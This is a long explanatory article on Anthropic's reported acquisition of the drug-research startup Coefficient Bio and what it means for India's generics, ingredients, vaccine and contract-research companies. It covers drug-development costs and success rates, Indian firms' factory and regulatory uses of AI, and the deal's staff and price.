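# What Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio means for India's pharmaceutical industry

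## India's drug industry and the steps by which a medicine is made

India's pharmaceutical industry is one of the largest in the world by volume, but it ranks much lower by value. It mainly makes generics, which are copies of chemical medicines that a company may sell once the original's patents no longer block it. Indian companies also make vaccines, supply ingredients to other drug makers, and do contract research and manufacturing for foreign companies. They have discovered few new drugs.

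In April 2026, news outlets reported that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, had bought Coefficient Bio, a drug-research startup with fewer than ten people, for about $400 million in stock. The Indian newspaper Mint asked what the purchase meant for India's drug makers. AI for drug research first affects the early steps of making a medicine, while most Indian companies make their money from the late steps. Whether and how soon changes in the early steps affect the late ones depends on the steps in between.

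### From a target to an approved drug

A drug attaches to a target in the body, usually a protein, and changes how that target works. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* (Vost, Ziv and Deane, 2025) describes how researchers choose a target. They find genetic or biochemical evidence that links a molecule to a disease, then try to confirm that interfering with it would help a patient. Researchers may not discover for years that they chose the wrong target, because a drug can act on its target exactly as intended and leave the patient no better.

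Chemists then look for a hit, a molecule that acts on the target at all. The traditional method is brute force, with robots testing a library of hundreds of thousands of compounds. The hit rate, the share that turn out to work, is usually well below 1%. *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data for drug discovery* gives the example of a screen against an opioid receptor in which 51 of 284,220 compounds proved active, or about one in 5,600. Chemists can also start from small fragments that stick weakly to the target and build them up, or use software to pick or invent molecules that fit the target's three-dimensional shape. Molecule design is where small drug companies mostly use AI. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, looked at programmes whose use of AI the institute had verified, and the largest group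 used it to design a molecule, typically against a target that biologists already knew. (IQVIA, the institute's parent, runs clinical trials for drug companies and sells data about them.)

A hit needs much more work before it can become a medicine. Chemists repeatedly design a variant, make it, test it, and use the result to choose the next one. They want a molecule that binds the target more tightly and has little effect on other proteins. It also has to dissolve, survive stomach acid and stay in the body long enough to work. Improving one property often worsens another, so a programme may go through thousands of compounds. According to *DrugGym* (Retchin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), half of all discovery programmes never produce a candidate fit for the next stage, and those that do can take more than four and a half years and $13.5 million on average to get there.

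The next stage is preclinical work, in which researchers test the drug in the laboratory and in animals to find a plausible dose and detect toxic effects. If the results look acceptable, the company asks a regulator for permission to start human trials. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Trials come in three phases, which van Puffelen, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trained Immunity*. Phase 1 tests whether people can tolerate the drug. Some 20 to 100 volunteers, usually healthy, take it in small groups, and each new group gets a higher dose until side effects or a preset limit prevent a further increase. Phase 2 involves several hundred patients and is typically the first real test of whether the drug works against the disease. It is also used to find the right dose. Phase 3 compares the drug with the best existing treatment in 300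 to 3,000 patients. The regulator then reviews the whole file and decides whether the company may sell the drug.

### Time, cost and failure

The most transparent recent figures come from the US health department and its contractors. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, worked from thousands of negotiated trial contracts signed between 2000 and 2018, where most earlier studies had relied on what companies chose to report about themselves. Their averages across all diseases, in 2018 dollars, are these:

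| Stage | Length (months) | Spending per candidate ($ million) | People per trial | Share that go on to the next stage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and preclinical work | 31.2 | 11.8 | – | 68.0 |
| Phase 1 | 27.8 | 7.1 | 51 | 60.2 |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 | 21.0 | 235 | 35.9 |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 | 89.3 | 630 | 65.5 |
| Regulator's review | 16.2 | 2.6 | – | 88.3 |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives a candidate an 8.5% chance of becoming a medicine. Of 100 candidates that start, 68 reach human trials, about 41 reach Phase 2, 15 reach Phase 3, and eight or nine become medicines. For a drug that has reached Phase 1, the table implies a 12.5% chance, slightly above the usual industry benchmark of 10% given in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025). These are averages, and success rates vary widely by disease.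 Drugs against infections succeed 15.5% of the time and cancer drugs 4.1%.

Phase 2 has the lowest success rate, and the reasons affect how much AI can help. Vost and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which lack of effect explained more than half of Phase 2 failures and more than 60% of Phase 3 failures, with safety problems explaining another 20–25%. Lack of effect can mean that the molecule binds too weakly or never reaches the right tissue, which better design can in principle fix. It can also mean that the target was wrong, in which case a better molecule would still fail. Roland reports that success rates across the industry were the same in 2025 as in 2024.

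The phases overlap, since a company may begin Phase 2 before the last Phase 1 results are in. Allowing for this, the model of Sertkaya and colleagues puts the time from the start of laboratory work to approval at just under ten years. More recent data show longer times. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median for clinical development alone at ten years in 2025. The median was 8.9 years in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that companies needed 16.3 months to enrol their patients, up from 14.9, and that the gaps between trials grew by three months. A better-designed molecule does not shorten enrolment or the gaps between trials. IQVIA sells services meant to shorten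 these delays, so it has a reason to emphasise them.

The first row of the table is the least certain, and it is the row that AI should change most. Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, the longer government report behind the figures, count the 31 months from the first synthesis of the compound, even though they include the earlier search for a target and hit in the same stage. Retchin and colleagues allow more than four and a half years to reach a preclinical candidate. The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process* allows about six years for discovery and another two or three for preclinical work. The baseline for estimating how much laboratory time AI could save therefore ranges from two and a half to nine years. The cost figure is no more certain. Companies do not publish laboratory costs per candidate, so Sertkaya and Berger used a ratio of laboratory to trial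 spending from a 2016 study based on confidential company data.

The early steps' share of a drug's cost depends on whether the total includes failed candidates and the years spent waiting for revenue. A single successful drug costs $172.7 million in cash, including studies done after approval, and discovery and preclinical work make up about 7% of that. But a company has to pay for nearly twelve candidates to get one approval. Including the failures raises the total to $515.8 million and the early share to 27%. Companies also spend this money years before they earn any back. Sertkaya and colleagues account for that wait by adding a cost of capital of 11% a year, which brings the total to $879.3 million and the early share to 40%.

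Large companies spend much more than this. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP boom* gives an average of $2.67 billion per drug in 2025, up from $2.23 billion the year before. Deloitte starts from everything that 20 big companies spend on research, including failures. The government estimate starts from the cost of individual trials and leaves out developing a manufacturing process and building a plant, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

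### What happens when the patents end

Once a drug is approved, its owner manufactures and sells it without competition from direct copies until the patents expire. A patent generally lasts twenty years from the application date, and companies usually apply before human trials begin, so a large part of the term has passed by the time the drug goes on sale.

After that, anyone with a suitable factory may apply to sell a generic. The applicant has to show that its version contains the same active ingredient (the substance that produces a medicine's effect) and delivers the same amount of it into the blood, but does not have to repeat the trials. The generic maker avoids nearly everything in the table above, including the failures, and competes on the cost of making a known molecule well.

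Indian companies came to specialise in this largely because of patent law. In 1971 foreign firms held more than 70% of the Indian medicine market, and 33 of the 50 leading companies were foreign. These figures come from a speech by Yusuf Hamied, chairman of the drug maker Cipla, which the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, a trade body of large Indian producers, reprints in *The Alchemy of Cure* (2025). The Patents Act of 1970 ended patents on medicines themselves and kept them only for the processes of making them. An Indian company that found a different way to make a medicine could then sell it in India while it was still under patent in Europe and America. For the next three decades, Indian companies made money from process chemistry, finding cheap and reliable ways to make medicines that others had discovered, without needing to pick a target or run a Phase 2 trial.

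India brought back product patents in 2005 to meet its World Trade Organization obligations. New inventions, including medicines, now get twenty years of protection, according to *The Indian Pharmaceutical Industry* (2025) by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. Indian companies could no longer copy new foreign drugs, but they could still copy older ones, and more foreign patents expired every year. Medicine exports were $729 million in 1998–99 and have since passed $28 billion, by the Alliance's count. The new law made it safer for foreign companies to send unpatented or newly patented molecules to Indian laboratories, which helped the contract business. It also gave Indian firms a reason to look for drugs of their own, though Nishith Desai Associates still does not regard India as an innovator's market.

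### How each kind of company earns its money

Generic makers such as Sun Pharma, Dr. Reddy's and Cipla are the core of the industry. In India they sell mostly branded generics, copies with a trade name that doctors learn to prescribe. In the United States, pharmacists can usually swap one copy for another and the cheapest tends to sell best, so companies profit by launching before many rivals have pushed the price down. Some companies move into products that are harder to make, such as injections and inhalers. The consultancy Bain & Company expects the world market for these specialty generics to grow by 12% a year, compared with 7% for ordinary ones. Finished medicines make up more than 70% of India's drug exports.

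About another fifth of exports consists of active ingredients and the chemicals used to make them. Companies such as Divi's Laboratories and Cohance sell these to other drug makers, who buy in bulk and care about purity, price and steady delivery. India also imports large amounts of these materials, about 72% of them from China.

The Serum Institute of India and Bharat Biotech lead in vaccines. India makes roughly 60% of the world's vaccines and meets a similar share of demand from UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, according to *India's Pharma and Life Sciences Innovation Opportunity* (2026), a report by the Boston Consulting Group and HealthKois, a fund that invests in Indian healthcare companies. Public buyers such as UNICEF order very large quantities at low prices per dose.

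Biosimilars are a smaller and newer business. Many modern medicines, such as antibodies, are large molecules that manufacturers make in living cells. Cells never produce exactly the same thing twice, so a competitor can offer only a close copy, called a biosimilar, and has to do more testing than a generic maker to show that the remaining differences do not matter. The expense keeps some competitors out and keeps prices higher. Biocon and Zydus are in this market. BCG puts India's biosimilar exports at about $0.8 billion a year and projects $4.2 billion by 2030.

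Contract research companies do laboratory or clinical research for other companies for a fee. One that also develops production processes and manufactures is called a contract research, development and manufacturing organisation (CRDMO). Syngene, Sai Life Sciences and Aragen are Indian examples. The client typically owns the molecule throughout and pays first for chemists' time or a defined project, then for batches of the finished substance. The contractor is paid for its work whether or not the drug succeeds, but if the drug fails, the contractor loses manufacturing orders that might have followed for years. These companies matter particularly to the question Mint raised because theirs is the only sizeable Indian business whose daily work includes the early steps, making and testing many variants of a molecule for a client's programme.

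Several of the same groups, including Zydus, Glenmark and Wockhardt, also develop new drugs, but on a small scale by world standards. BCG estimates that India as a whole spends $2–3 billion a year on drug research, compared with $70–75 billion in the United States.

### What the $55 billion counts

Articles about the industry usually give its size as about $55 billion, which combines domestic sales and exports in roughly equal halves. Bain & Company uses that number for the "Indian market", which could be mistaken for what Indians spend on medicine, but it also says that the export market is as large as the domestic one and puts exports at $27 billion for 2023. The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance gives a slightly higher total of $58 billion, also evenly split. Nishith Desai Associates puts exports at $27.9 billion for the financial year 2023–24, close to Bain's figure.

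BCG and Bain both report that India supplies about 20% of the world's generics and about 40% of American demand for them, measured by volume. Its share by value is much smaller. Bain finds that Indian generics have less than 5% of the North American market by value, and that India ranks third in the world for drug exports by volume but eleventh by value, with 3% of the total. Some of the gap may come from comparing Indian export prices with American selling prices, but much of it reflects how little Indian companies receive for each pill. A small change in manufacturing costs or ingredient prices therefore affects the industry more than most developments in drug discovery do.

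The contract sector is much harder to size, and the two figures in circulation both come from BCG. Its July 2026 report with HealthKois puts the Indian contract research, development and manufacturing (CRDMO) market at about $8 billion in 2024. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Agarwalla, Suryaprakash and colleagues, 2025) put it at $3–3.5 billion. Growth cannot explain the difference, since the larger figure is for the earlier year. BCG doesn't define the market where it gives either figure, and the most likely explanation is that the two figures count different kinds of work. Much Indian contract work consists of making long-established ingredients and tablets for other companies' labels. A figure that included all of that work, along with fees for running clinical trials, would be considerably larger than one limited to work on new drugs still under patent.

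The forecasts differ in the same way. Agarwalla and colleagues expect the sector to reach $22–25 billion by 2035, which would require growth of 20% or more every year for a decade. The later report gives an annual growth rate of about 13%, which from its higher starting point would lead to roughly $31 billion by the same date. The contract business today is equivalent to between 6% and 15% of the industry's $55 billion, depending on which estimate is used. Neither total shows how much of the business is research, the part that AI could replace or multiply.

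## Before April 2026: what Indian drug companies used AI for

When the Coefficient deal became public, India's large drug companies were already using AI, mostly in and around their factories. Start-ups such as Peptris, in Bengaluru, and contract companies such as Syngene used it to design molecules, but the generic makers used it in the work that earns them money. The Indian School of Business (2026), drawing on a discussion with industry leaders, found the most reliable gains in predicting when machines need maintenance, analysing quality problems and raising yields.

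Most of these factory tools are statistical models trained on a plant's own measurements. Generative AI models such as Claude, which write text and code, arrived later, and drug companies use them mainly for documents. Companies and consultants often count both as AI, along with dashboards and robots that use neither.

### How many companies used it

EY's *48% of healthcare and pharma companies poised to integrate first-Gen AI solution* (2024) found that 28% of the healthcare and life sciences executives surveyed had put a first generative AI tool in place. For drug companies alone, EY (2025) reported that half had started a proof of concept (a small test of whether a tool works) and 25% had generative AI in routine use. It also found that 75% had seen lower costs and more satisfied customers.

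Those figures probably come from very few companies. EY surveyed about 125 executives across nine sectors and did not state how many worked in pharmaceuticals. Every result it gave for drug companies is 25%, 50% or 75%, which is what four respondents would produce. Eight or twelve could also produce it, though that is less likely. The healthcare results, 33%, 44%, 56% and 66%, all look like ninths, which would fit nine respondents. Eight days later, EY's *Scaling AI in pharma* (2025), written with Microsoft, restated the 75% as the share of executives in India's life sciences industry who confirmed that AI had "significantly" contributed to lower costs.

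Larger surveys cover all industries together, so drug companies may be above or below the averages given here. EY's *The AIdea of India*, a 2025 survey of more than 200 business leaders, found that 47% of organisations had several generative AI uses running and 23% were at an early stage or in pilots. In Deloitte's *Indian enterprises lead global peers in at-scale AI adoption* (2026), 40% of Indian respondents reported significant or full use of AI, compared with about 28% worldwide.

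EY's strategy arm, EY-Parthenon, launched another report at the BioAsia conference in Hyderabad in February 2026. The announcement, *AI-Powered Platforms for Discovery, R&D and Connected Manufacturing* (EY, 2026), describes how AI is changing drug research but does not estimate how many Indian companies use it. *Pharma Giants Sun Pharma & Glenmark Embrace AI for Drug Development* (Singh, 2026) gives an estimate of about 20% of Indian drug companies but names no source. The article appeared on Whalesbook, an investor site with a disclaimer that AI may have generated some of its content.

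McKinsey's *Re-Wiring India Life Sciences Industry in a Tech and AI-Powered World* (2026), a talk given to Indian drug makers that same month, reported that 88% of companies used generative AI in at least one part of the business, but 83% saw no material contribution to operating profit. These figures, too, cover all industries.

### Running the production line

A tablet line constantly produces readings, such as the moisture of the powder and the force of the press. A model trained on earlier batches learns which combinations of readings preceded good batches, and can warn operators while they can still change a setting. Engineers can also build a digital twin, a software copy of the line, to test a new setting or schedule before they touch the machines. These tools save money by reducing wasted material and stoppages, and by getting more output from the same equipment.

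The best-documented Indian case is a Dr. Reddy's plant at Bachupally, in Hyderabad, which can make more than ten billion units a year, all for export. From 2017 to 2021, the cost of making 1,000 pills there fell by 43%, output rose by 56%, and incidents per batch fell by 76%, according to *Establishing a digital lighthouse* (Sharma, 2023). Sanjay Sharma ran the company's manufacturing, so these are the company's own numbers.

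Sharma does not separate the effect of AI from that of the plant's many other changes. Of the 43 digital projects listed, 15 are analytics, two are digital twins, and most of the rest are dashboards, warehouse robots and automated paperwork. Dr. Reddy's said in October 2022 that the project behind these tools had begun two years earlier, so most of the measured period came before the project started. Higher output also lowers the cost per pill without any AI, because the same building and staff make more pills. If all the plant's costs were fixed, 56% more output would by itself cut the cost per pill by 36%. The true effect must be smaller, since a plant that makes more pills also buys more materials, but it could still account for a good part of the 43%.

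The measured gains also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. They came from older methods, and it is not clear that a better version of Claude would have added much.

Cipla ran a similar programme at 22 Indian sites at once and used digital tools in more than 30 ways at its tablet plant in Indore, according to Pharma Industrial India's *Cipla's OSD plant bags Global Lighthouse Network recognition*. The World Economic Forum added the Cipla and Dr. Reddy's plants to its Global Lighthouse Network, a list of technically advanced factories, in October 2022. When the list had reached 172 sites, Outlook Business' *Jubilant Ingrevia from India joins WEF's Global Lighthouse Network* named no other Indian maker of finished medicines on it. The Forum runs the network with McKinsey, which sells advice on this kind of project, but an independent panel picks the factories.

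Biological medicines should gain more from this sort of control, because living cells behave less predictably than chemical reactions. A model can forecast how a batch of cells will grow and adjust conditions during the run. The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance's *From Scale to Science* (2026), a McKinsey presentation to the industry, claims at least 20% higher yields and an 80% drop in the variability of key quality measures. McKinsey cites its own analysis for these figures and names no company, Indian or foreign.

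### Finding the cause of quality problems

When a batch departs from the approved process or fails a test, staff have to work out why, decide whether the company can sell the medicine, and act to prevent a repeat. They search machine logs and old investigations, then write a report. They can also use a statistical model to look for conditions that often precede a failure, including ones nobody would think to check. Pharma Now describes a case at Lonza, a Swiss contract manufacturer, in which a model used data from across the factory, including attendance logs, to predict sterility failures in injectable medicines.

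The closest thing to an Indian measurement comes from a drug maker's 2021 presentation in the archive of the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance (2023). Analytics had cut the company's invalid "out of specification" results, in which a laboratory error makes a batch appear bad, by more than 35%. Each such result starts an investigation and can delay a good batch, so avoiding them saves time and stock.

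Language models can also retrieve similar past cases and draft the report. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, reports much shorter investigations in an early case at a contract testing laboratory. But *It's Not the AI,... It's the Way You Use It*, a 2025 article based on interviews with experts, warns that investigators already close cases in a hurry and blame human error, and that a language model might only help them do so faster. It recommends using the model to challenge the investigator's explanation and leaving the decision to people.

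In early 2026, Dilip Shanghvi, executive chairman of Sun Pharma, singled out finding root causes and choosing the right corrective action as uses of AI that companies could "immediately embrace" (quoted in Das, 2026, *AI Takes India Pharma Reins*). He expected more consistent products and possibly lower costs, but described this as an opportunity, not a result Sun had already achieved.

### Buying materials and planning production

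Press coverage of the Coefficient deal mentioned that Biocon, an Indian biosimilar maker, used AI in procurement. Such software gathers prices, delivery records and approvals for many suppliers, and shows buyers where the same material is cheaper. *Biocon Drives AI for Efficiency, Speed in Biopharma Race* (Shah, 2026) reports that AI had helped Biocon find more suppliers and get better prices. The company had also set up an AI office and a steering committee.

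The only figure given is a forecast that Biocon's whole AI programme, not just procurement, will improve revenue or costs by 3–5% over the next three to four years, and 3% more revenue is very different from 3% lower costs. Shah's article appeared on Whalesbook in the first days of a new technology chief, Mandar Ghatnekar, who took the post on 1 April 2026, according to Business Standard. The procurement example is therefore a second-hand account of early work with no measured saving. Such savings also take time, because a drug maker that finds a cheaper source of an active ingredient has to test the material, and often needs a regulator's agreement, before using it.

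In a related use, a model forecasts demand for each medicine from past orders, current stock and seasonal patterns. If the forecast is too high, stock expires in a warehouse, and if it is too low, the company pays to fly medicines that could have gone by ship. Sharma lists last-minute freight as one of the problems at Bachupally before the digital programme, and reports that the plant later moved 27% of its exports from air to sea. Better planning must have helped, though Sharma does not credit any single tool. The 2021 presentation in the Alliance's archive credits analytics with improving supply reliability by more than 50%.

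### Choosing a formulation

A generic maker has to choose a tablet's inactive ingredients and manufacturing process, which affect how fast the medicine dissolves and reaches the blood. Chemists make a test batch, measure how it dissolves, adjust the recipe and repeat, then give the best version to volunteers. If the blood levels do not match those of the original drug, the work starts again. A model trained on a company's earlier recipes can predict which new recipes are likely to match, so that chemists make fewer batches and fail fewer volunteer studies.

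This could be worth a lot to companies that depend on launching early. Dr. Reddy's *WEF Digital Lighthouse FTO3* lists shorter development, more successful volunteer studies and earlier launches among the goals of the company's data tools, but gives no results. In the presentation on biological medicines, McKinsey claims that simulation cuts the rounds of laboratory experiments from ten to six and development time by about 30%, again without naming a company.

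### Writing regulatory files and running trials

An application to sell a medicine can run to thousands of pages, many of which restate data from elsewhere in the file. A language model can draft these pages from tables and earlier applications, and staff then check the draft against the data. According to Singh, Glenmark chairman Glenn Saldanha expects AI's main short-term uses to be speeding up filings and the analysis of trial data. The article gives no results from Glenmark.

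The clearest example in India is a foreign company, Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs. It uses AI to draft regulatory documents, and its Bengaluru office handles a growing share of the preparation for its launches. In Outlook Business' *Novo Nordisk turns to AI and Bengaluru*, executive John Dawber says the gap between the last patient's final visit and the first application used to be about a year and a half, and that AI has shortened it "by months". In Bizz Buzz's *Pharma, life sciences GCCs cut drug timelines by 1–2 years* (2026), the consultancy KPMG estimates a larger saving, one to two years over the whole process, for the Indian offices of foreign drug companies in general. According to EY, 23 of the world's 50 largest life sciences companies have such offices in India, so many Indian staff now do this work, but their foreign employers benefit from the time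 saved.

AI can also help choose where to run a trial. Many hospitals that sign up recruit fewer patients than they promised. A model can rank hospitals using past recruitment, local patient records and competing trials. Novartis did this in 2023 for a 14,000-person trial of its cholesterol drug Leqvio. Choosing sites normally took four to six weeks, but Novartis did it in a two-hour meeting, its chief medical officer said in Aaj TV's *Drugmakers turn to AI to speed trials, regulatory submissions*. The trial finished recruiting with only 13 patients more than planned. A few weeks is a small part of a trial that lasts years, and Novartis estimates the total saving over a drug's development at months at most.

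Sun Pharma was the other Indian company that appeared in coverage of the deal. Singh reports Shanghvi's argument that AI could speed up Phase 3 trials, saving up to a year and a half between recruiting patients and submitting the application, but mentions no Sun trial that had become faster. In its own management discussion, which India Infoline reproduces, Sun also refers only generally to "companies" adopting data tools to optimise trials.

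The estimate is also ambitious. Even instant recruitment would save only the 16.3 months that enrolment takes in the IQVIA Institute's figures, so the rest of the saving would have to come from the paperwork after the trial. AI does little to shorten the treatment and follow-up of each patient, which take as long as the trial's design requires.

### What held companies back

Scattered data was the most common complaint. Joydeep Ghosh of Deloitte India told Das that hospitals, laboratories, insurers and drug companies keep their records in separate systems, often old ones that cannot exchange data. Drug companies have the same problem inside their own plants. Before Dr. Reddy's could use analytics at Bachupally, it had to digitise more than 250 processes, upgrade all the equipment and connect more than 50 sources of data. Sharma calls this a heavy investment but gives no amount. A company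 with thin margins on each pill may struggle to pay for the same work at dozens of plants.

Regulation can make AI harder to use in drug plants, but it can also push companies to adopt it. A plant has to validate any software that affects quality, which means proving that it works reliably and documenting every later change. That is difficult for a model that engineers keep retraining on new data. Ajaz Hussain, a former FDA official, called advanced AI in an unprepared plant "a warning letter waiting to happen", according to Pharma Now, and suggested starting with maintenance and raw-material checks. Madan Mohan Reddy, a director of Aurobindo Pharma, told an industry summit in February 2026 that regulators now expect closer control of plant data and that companies will find it hard to keep operating without AI, according to Rediff's *AI is fast becoming central to how drugs will be discovered*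 (2026).

AI talent was also scarce. In EY's 2025 survey of 200 Indian organisations, 59% reported a shortage, though this figure again covers all industries. Dr. Reddy's trained its own people, giving more than 200 employees advanced skills and retraining about 1,200 others.

Sharvil Patel, who heads Zydus Lifesciences and the Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, criticised the habit of testing AI in small projects that never spread. "Pilots become expensive demos," Patel told the summit. McKinsey likewise advised the audience to stop running pilots and plan for full scale from the start. McKinsey sells such large programmes, and its advice is hard to reconcile with validation, because a plant has to test a tool on a limited scale before trusting it with medicines. Patel also warned that technology companies might discover drugs faster than traditional drug makers, "and possibly better".

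## April 2026: the Coefficient Bio deal and Mint's question about India

On 2 April 2026, about two months after Patel's warning, *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* (Muppidi and Palazzolo, 2026) reported that Anthropic had bought Coefficient Bio, a New York startup of drug researchers. The article appeared in The Information, a technology news site, and attributed the price to one unnamed person with knowledge of the deal.

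Better evidence came the next day in *Anthropic Buys Stealth Dimension-Backed Coefficient Bio in $400M+ Stock Deal*. Newcomer (2026) had obtained a letter to fund investors from Dimension, a venture capital firm that owned half of Coefficient. The letter gave the price as just over $400 million, paid in Anthropic stock. TechInformed's *Anthropic moves deeper into biotech with reported Coefficient Bio deal* reports that sources close to the deal told TechCrunch it had closed but would not discuss the amount. Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* notes that PitchBook, a database of private companies, also lists the price as $400 million. PitchBook may have taken that figure from the press.

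### What Anthropic has confirmed

Anthropic declined to comment to Newcomer and had still not confirmed the deal when pharmaphorum published *AI giant Anthropic buys Coefficient Bio for $400m*. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company submits before it first sells shares to the public. IntuitionLabs' *Anthropic Acquires Coefficient Bio* (2026), updated two days later, reports that the filing confirms the purchase, gives April as the completion date and describes Coefficient as a developer of AI models for biological research.

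IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that sells AI services to drug companies, cites the filing as evidence of the purchase but relies on press reports for the price. The $400 million figure therefore still depends on Dimension's letter and The Information's unnamed source. The two agree, but the source could have seen the letter, so they may not be independent.

### The people Anthropic bought

Coefficient had disclosed very little about its work, so its staff are the best guide to what Anthropic was paying for. Fierce Biotech, citing PitchBook, reported six employees, IntuitionLabs gives six to eight, and pharmaphorum counted nine. The Information's source, who knew about the deal, said there were fewer than ten, which is consistent with the other counts.

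The chief executive, Aris Theologis, had been chief business officer at Evozyne, a life sciences company, and had set up its partnership with the chip maker Nvidia. Fierce Biotech also lists Joyce Hong, previously at the drug company Roivant Sciences, as a co-founder. The two scientific founders, Nathan Frey and Samuel Stanton, are machine-learning researchers. According to R&D World, both came from Prescient Design, the computational drug discovery unit of the American biotechnology company Genentech.

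Fierce Biotech instead reports that Frey worked at Biogen, a different American company, until September 2025, but Frey's own pages suggest otherwise. On Genentech's website, Frey gives a start date of June 2022 at Prescient Design. A 2025 CV still lists Prescient Design as Frey's employer. On the social network Bluesky, Frey identifies as a Coefficient co-founder and "Ex-Prescient Design", and does not mention Biogen. A few months at Biogen could just about fit between the CV and the startup, but Fierce Biotech more likely named the wrong company.

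At Genentech, Frey led 15 scientists and engineers who worked on biological foundation models and on finding and improving antibodies. According to Frey's CV, the share of Genentech's drug projects with AI researchers as team leads rose from zero to more than 25%. This figure is self-reported and doesn't show whether those projects did better than the others.

Much of the founders' earlier work is public. Frey's *About Me* mentions more than 20 scientific papers, on materials as well as biology. His *Portfolio* describes LOBSTER, a software library for building protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which researchers can write as a string of letters. A model trained on many such strings learns which sequences resemble natural proteins and can help propose or assess new ones. Genentech released LOBSTER under an open licence, so an Indian company can download it without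 paying Genentech or Anthropic. Stanton contributed to Cortex, a deep learning design for drug discovery, and to Beignet, an open library for biological research.

The most impressive laboratory result attributed to Coefficient's team comes from Wyde, a newsletter. It credits the team with protein and antibody design models that had a 97–100% success rate in "expression", and with a 2024 Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Expression means that living cells produced the designed protein. This is a real test, since cells can't make many of the sequences a computer might propose, but a protein can pass it without binding its target or treating anything. The award came a year before Coefficient existed, so the work must date from the founders' previous jobs.

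None of this shows what technology Anthropic acquired. IntuitionLabs points out that LOBSTER, a public library built at Genentech, is not evidence that Coefficient owned its own models.

### What Coefficient was building

According to The Information, Coefficient was developing a platform that would let AI plan a biotechnology company's drug research and development, manage its regulatory strategy for clinical trials, and identify new drug opportunities. These tasks mostly involve deciding which drug to work on and how. The list does not include designing molecules, the founders' earlier speciality, though that could form part of a research plan.

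Planning research means choosing which experiment to do next and when to give up on a candidate. The core of regulatory strategy is deciding what evidence a regulator will want and which trials could supply it. The search for opportunities comes before both, and involves finding a disease and a target for which a new drug has a reasonable chance of working and of finding a market. People in drug companies do all this by reading papers, patents, trial records and regulators' documents, and then arguing about them. A general model such as Claude can already read and summarise that material. Coefficient seems to have bet that AI could also make, or at least propose, the choices. In a January recruiting post quoted by Newcomer, Stanton wrote, "It will change everything about how the industry learns and makes decisions."

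A system that helped companies choose better drug targets could be worth more than one that designed better molecules, because avoiding bad targets would save companies the most expensive trials. But such a system is very hard to prove, because a company may wait years for the trial that shows whether it chose the right target, while it can test a newly designed molecule in a laboratory within weeks.

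Coefficient had not had time to collect evidence of that kind. It was eight months old by Newcomer's account, and The Information dates its founding to the autumn of 2025. IntuitionLabs reports that the company had no products on sale and no revenue. Newcomer describes its aim as "artificial superintelligence for science".

### What the price shows

The price comes to about $44 million per employee if Coefficient had nine employees, or $67 million if it had six. Very little of that can reflect money already spent on the platform. Dimension told its investors that it had made an annualised return of 38,513%, which would multiply an investment by about 386 in a year and by about 53 in eight months. Its half of Coefficient was worth about $200 million at the sale price, so it put in roughly $4 million if it invested everything at the start. If it invested some of the money later, the total would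 be somewhat larger but still small compared with the price.

Several articles compared the deal with Anthropic's valuation, which was $380 billion in a February 2026 funding round. The $400 million price is about 0.105% of that. *Anthropic buoys biotech ambitions with 400 million acquisition* describes this as 0.1% dilution, meaning that existing shareholders gave up a thousandth of the company.

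The comparison shows that Anthropic could afford the purchase without straining its finances, especially as it kept its cash. It is less useful for judging the actual dilution, which, as IntuitionLabs points out, depends on how many shares Anthropic issued and on what terms. It also can't show whether Coefficient was worth $400 million. The sellers accepted shares that were not yet publicly traded, at a value that private investors had set, and what they eventually receive depends on Anthropic's later share price. A tenth of a per cent is also a poor guide to how seriously Anthropic took drug research, since almost any purchase of a ten-person company would look small beside $380 billion.

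For an Indian drug maker, a more useful comparison is with research budgets. BCG estimates that India spends a total of $2–3 billion a year on drug research, so Anthropic paid the equivalent of 13–20% of that annual total for fewer than ten people. Anthropic paid in stock, while research budgets are cash, but Indian companies that want such researchers are competing with buyers who can make offers like this.

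### Why AI companies were entering drug research

Anthropic had been selling to drug companies for about six months. It launched Claude for Life Sciences, a version of its product for pharmaceutical and biotechnology researchers, in October 2025, and Claude for Healthcare in January 2026. Sanofi, AbbVie and Novo Nordisk were already customers, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*. Coefficient's staff joined the group behind these products, led by Eric Kauderer-Abrams. In January, he had told Fierce Biotech that healthcare and life sciences were among the company's largest strategic bets. He said Claude should have skills ranging from early discovery to selling the finished drug, and should connect to the software scientists already use.

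Drug development is a commercially attractive market for AI companies. Deloitte calculates that a large company spends $2.67 billion on each drug, so a tool that saved 1% would be worth nearly $27 million per drug. Much of the work is also reading, writing, coding and analysing data, which general models already do for other customers. An AI company can therefore enter the market with a product it has largely built, and hire specialists to adapt it to the industry.

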